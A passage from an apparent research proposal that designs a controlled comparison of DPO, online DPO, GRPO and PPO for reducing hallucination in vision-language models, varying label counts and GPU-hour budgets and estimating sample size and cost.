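Settling the question would require training the same model with the same labels in several ways. OViP came closest by comparing stored and fresh answers under the same loss, but it did not vary the number of labels or match the GPU-hours. A fuller experiment could start with 16,000 human comparisons between a model's own answers, and use them to run DPO and to train one reward model for all the other methods.

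| Training | Source of answers | Source of preferences | Update rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on human labels | Starting model | People | DPO loss |
| DPO on scored answers | Starting model, many more prompts | Reward model | DPO loss |
| Iterative DPO | Latest policy, once per round | Reward model | DPO loss |
| Online DPO | Current policy | Reward model | DPO loss |
| GRPO | Current policy | Reward model | Clipped, with a group average |
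| PPO | Current policy | Reward model | Clipped, with a value model |

Existing studies omit DPO on scored answers more often than any other run. Comparing it with DPO on human labels would show how much a reward model helps by extending the labels to new prompts. Comparing it with online DPO, which uses the same reward model and loss, would show how much it helps to sample new answers during training. Comparing online DPO with GRPO would test the effect of the update rule, and comparing GRPO with PPO would mainly test the effect of the value model.

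Each method should run with 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 comparisons, and with limits of 10, 50 and 250 GPU-hours on identical hardware. Those hours should include sampling, scoring and reward-model training. Every method should also get the same number of trial runs to choose its settings, including β. The same β restrains the methods to different degrees, so the results should also show how far each policy moved from the reference model.

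The main outcome should be the number of labels or GPU-hours needed to reach a target, such as a 15% hallucination rate with no loss of coverage. The coverage requirement avoids rewarding a method for stopping early or describing less. AMBER alone is too small for this test. Detecting a two-point difference near a 20% hallucination rate in four out of five experiments would require about 6,300 images if the two models' errors were independent, but somewhat fewer are enough because both models describe the same images.

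With three random seeds, the plan requires 162 runs and at most 16,740 GPU-hours, not counting the trial runs. That is about three times the GPU-hours of one online pass for InternVL3.5's 8B model. The comparisons would cost about $4,800 at LLaVA-RLHF's price. A second set of labels, with corrections instead of comparisons, would test whether the ranking depends on the kind of label.
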